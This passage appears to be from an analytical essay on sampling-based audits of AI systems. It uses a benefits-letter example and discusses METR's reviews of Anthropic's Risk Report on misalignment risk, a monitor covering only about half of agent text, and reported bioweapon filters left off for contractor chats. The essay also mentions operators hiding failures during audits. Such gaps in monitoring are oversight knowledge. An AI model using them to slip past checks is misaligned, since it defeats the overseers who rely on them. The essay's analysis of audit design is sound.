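These ratings are judgements, and Gomez and colleagues don't attach measured rates to them. If the ratings are roughly right, they support part of the reasoning behind reduced audits, because a regulator could rely on last quarter's tests of logging and monitoring for longer than on last quarter's sample of the model's outputs.

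For the surrounding systems, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to test controls in live use, for instance by checking whether the logs capture the relevant interactions. Audits could range from annual to continuous, and Gomez and colleagues favour different frequencies for different risks. More frequent audits keep the evidence current but take up more of the developers' time.

They also cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days. If the benefits agency adopted new models that often, it would have to recalibrate in about three of every four quarters. The auditor would then check 3,239 letters a year, a reduction of only 23%, compared with 68% with one calibration a year. The agency might reasonably skip some new models to stay in the reduced phase.

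### What auditors learn from better access

Two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on access. Anthropic published the report in August with some passages removed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

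An outsider who saw only the public version would have overestimated how reliable the control was, and in a reduced audit, that mistake would make the sample too small. Suppose an auditor concludes from public evidence that the agency's controls miss 12.5% of material errors, which justifies a quarterly sample of 92 letters. If withheld examples raise the estimated miss rate to 30%, the auditor needs 179 letters to keep audit risk at 5%.

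Even the public version shows some gaps. One of Anthropic's main monitors covers about half of the text that the company's AI agents process internally, and the company acknowledges that monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents. If an operator's only control were a monitor that covered half of its outputs, and failures were equally common in both halves, the control would miss at least half of the failures. The auditor would then need to check at least 230 letters a quarter.

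The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private information. The evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access changed the result.

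Anthropic could veto or redact the October review but made no redactions. It could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether they affected its findings. A regulator would need at least that right, and preferably a legal right to publish its conclusion without the operator's consent.

### The case for reduced audits

The simplest argument for reduced audits is that they save time. If each letter takes an hour to check, heavy checking every quarter takes 4,196 hours a year for one system, and the two-phase design takes 1,325. A regulator with 42,000 hours a year could heavily check 10 such systems, or use the two-phase design for 31. Even if tests of controls took another 200 hours per system, the regulator could cover 27 with the two-phase design.

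Auditing more systems is probably worth the weaker checks on each. A system with a 2% failure rate would almost certainly fail its first calibration test, but if nobody audits it, the problem will go unnoticed. With weaker checks, the regulator would take longer to detect systems that get worse later, so it could keep the heaviest checking for those that would do the most damage in the meantime.

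Lighter checking can also reward quality. An operator that pays for the audit would save the cost of 2,871 hours a year by staying in the reduced phase. A system only just under the 1% limit will usually fail calibration, so the operator has a reason to stay well below the limit.

The prospect of reduced audits also gives operators a reason to hide failures or improve only during calibration, so the regulator needs heavy audits in randomly chosen quarters and unannounced tests. This risk is a weaker argument against rewarding good results at all, because under constant heavy checking a careful operator has the same audit costs as a careless one.

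### The case against

Audits of outputs can expose private information. A caseworker who checks a benefit letter must read the person's file, which may include medical or financial details. This objection applies to all such audits, but the two-phase design reduces the number of files read by about two thirds. Automated searches of the whole log for rare failures are harder to defend because they process everyone's data. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect a company's secrets that might also help here, such as letting a few auditors see sensitive material on site.

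The auditor may also become too close to the operator. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that most major platforms chose one of the four largest accounting firms, and that EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, to evaluate it from inside the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

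Auditors paid by the company they audit can still be useful, as the many negative DSA opinions show. But reduced audits increase the danger of lenient ratings, because rating the controls generously also reduces the auditor's own work, as in the EU's cohesion funds. The regulator could have someone else re-check some of the outputs. It could also choose the auditor and charge the operator a fee. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors.

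A passed audit can make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six METR researchers can't audit a whole AI laboratory. He has seen security auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

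Krell's criticism is convincing for a broad review in which the auditors choose where to look. It applies less to a random sample from a complete log, because six people could easily check 92 letters a quarter, and the result would apply to all the letters. The regulator can limit false reassurance by publishing exactly what a pass means. For the calibration test, a pass would mean that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more had at most a 5% chance of passing. The notice should also name the kinds of failure the audit could not have found.

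### Common errors and rare disasters

The most serious objection to a reduced audit is that it may miss a rare failure that does enormous harm. But checking 1,049 letters instead of 92 would barely improve the chance of catching such a failure, because ruling out a rate of one in ten million would require checking about 30 years of the agency's letters.

Sampling is much better suited to auditing for wrong benefit amounts than for AI help with building biological weapons. Wrong amounts may appear in one benefit letter in a hundred, a caseworker can recognise them in about an hour, and the agency can usually correct them afterwards. A regulator can set a tolerable error rate and measure whether the system meets it. No rate of help with biological weapons would be acceptable, and one failure could be irreversible.

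Tests of controls are much more useful for rare disasters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make bioweapons didn't run on the chats of the company's contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. If ten of the 133 million chats had contained dangerous help, a random sample of 299 would have had about a 0.002% chance of including one. But an auditor who checked whether the filters ran would have found the problem from a single contractor chat, even a harmless one.

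The auditor would have had to include contractors in the population, because the filters could have run on every chat in a sample drawn only from customers. If contractors had accounted for 5% of all chats, a sample of 59 chats from all users would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from a contractor. With a 1% share, the chance would have been only 45%, so testing each group of users separately would be safer.

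A filter can be running and still miss dangerous outputs, so the auditor also needs to test it with planted examples, including new attempts to get around it. Good results from ordinary letters or chats are almost no evidence of how the filter handles an attack, so they don't justify doing fewer of these tests. A regulator could therefore sample fewer everyday outputs while testing the controls against severe harm as heavily as before.
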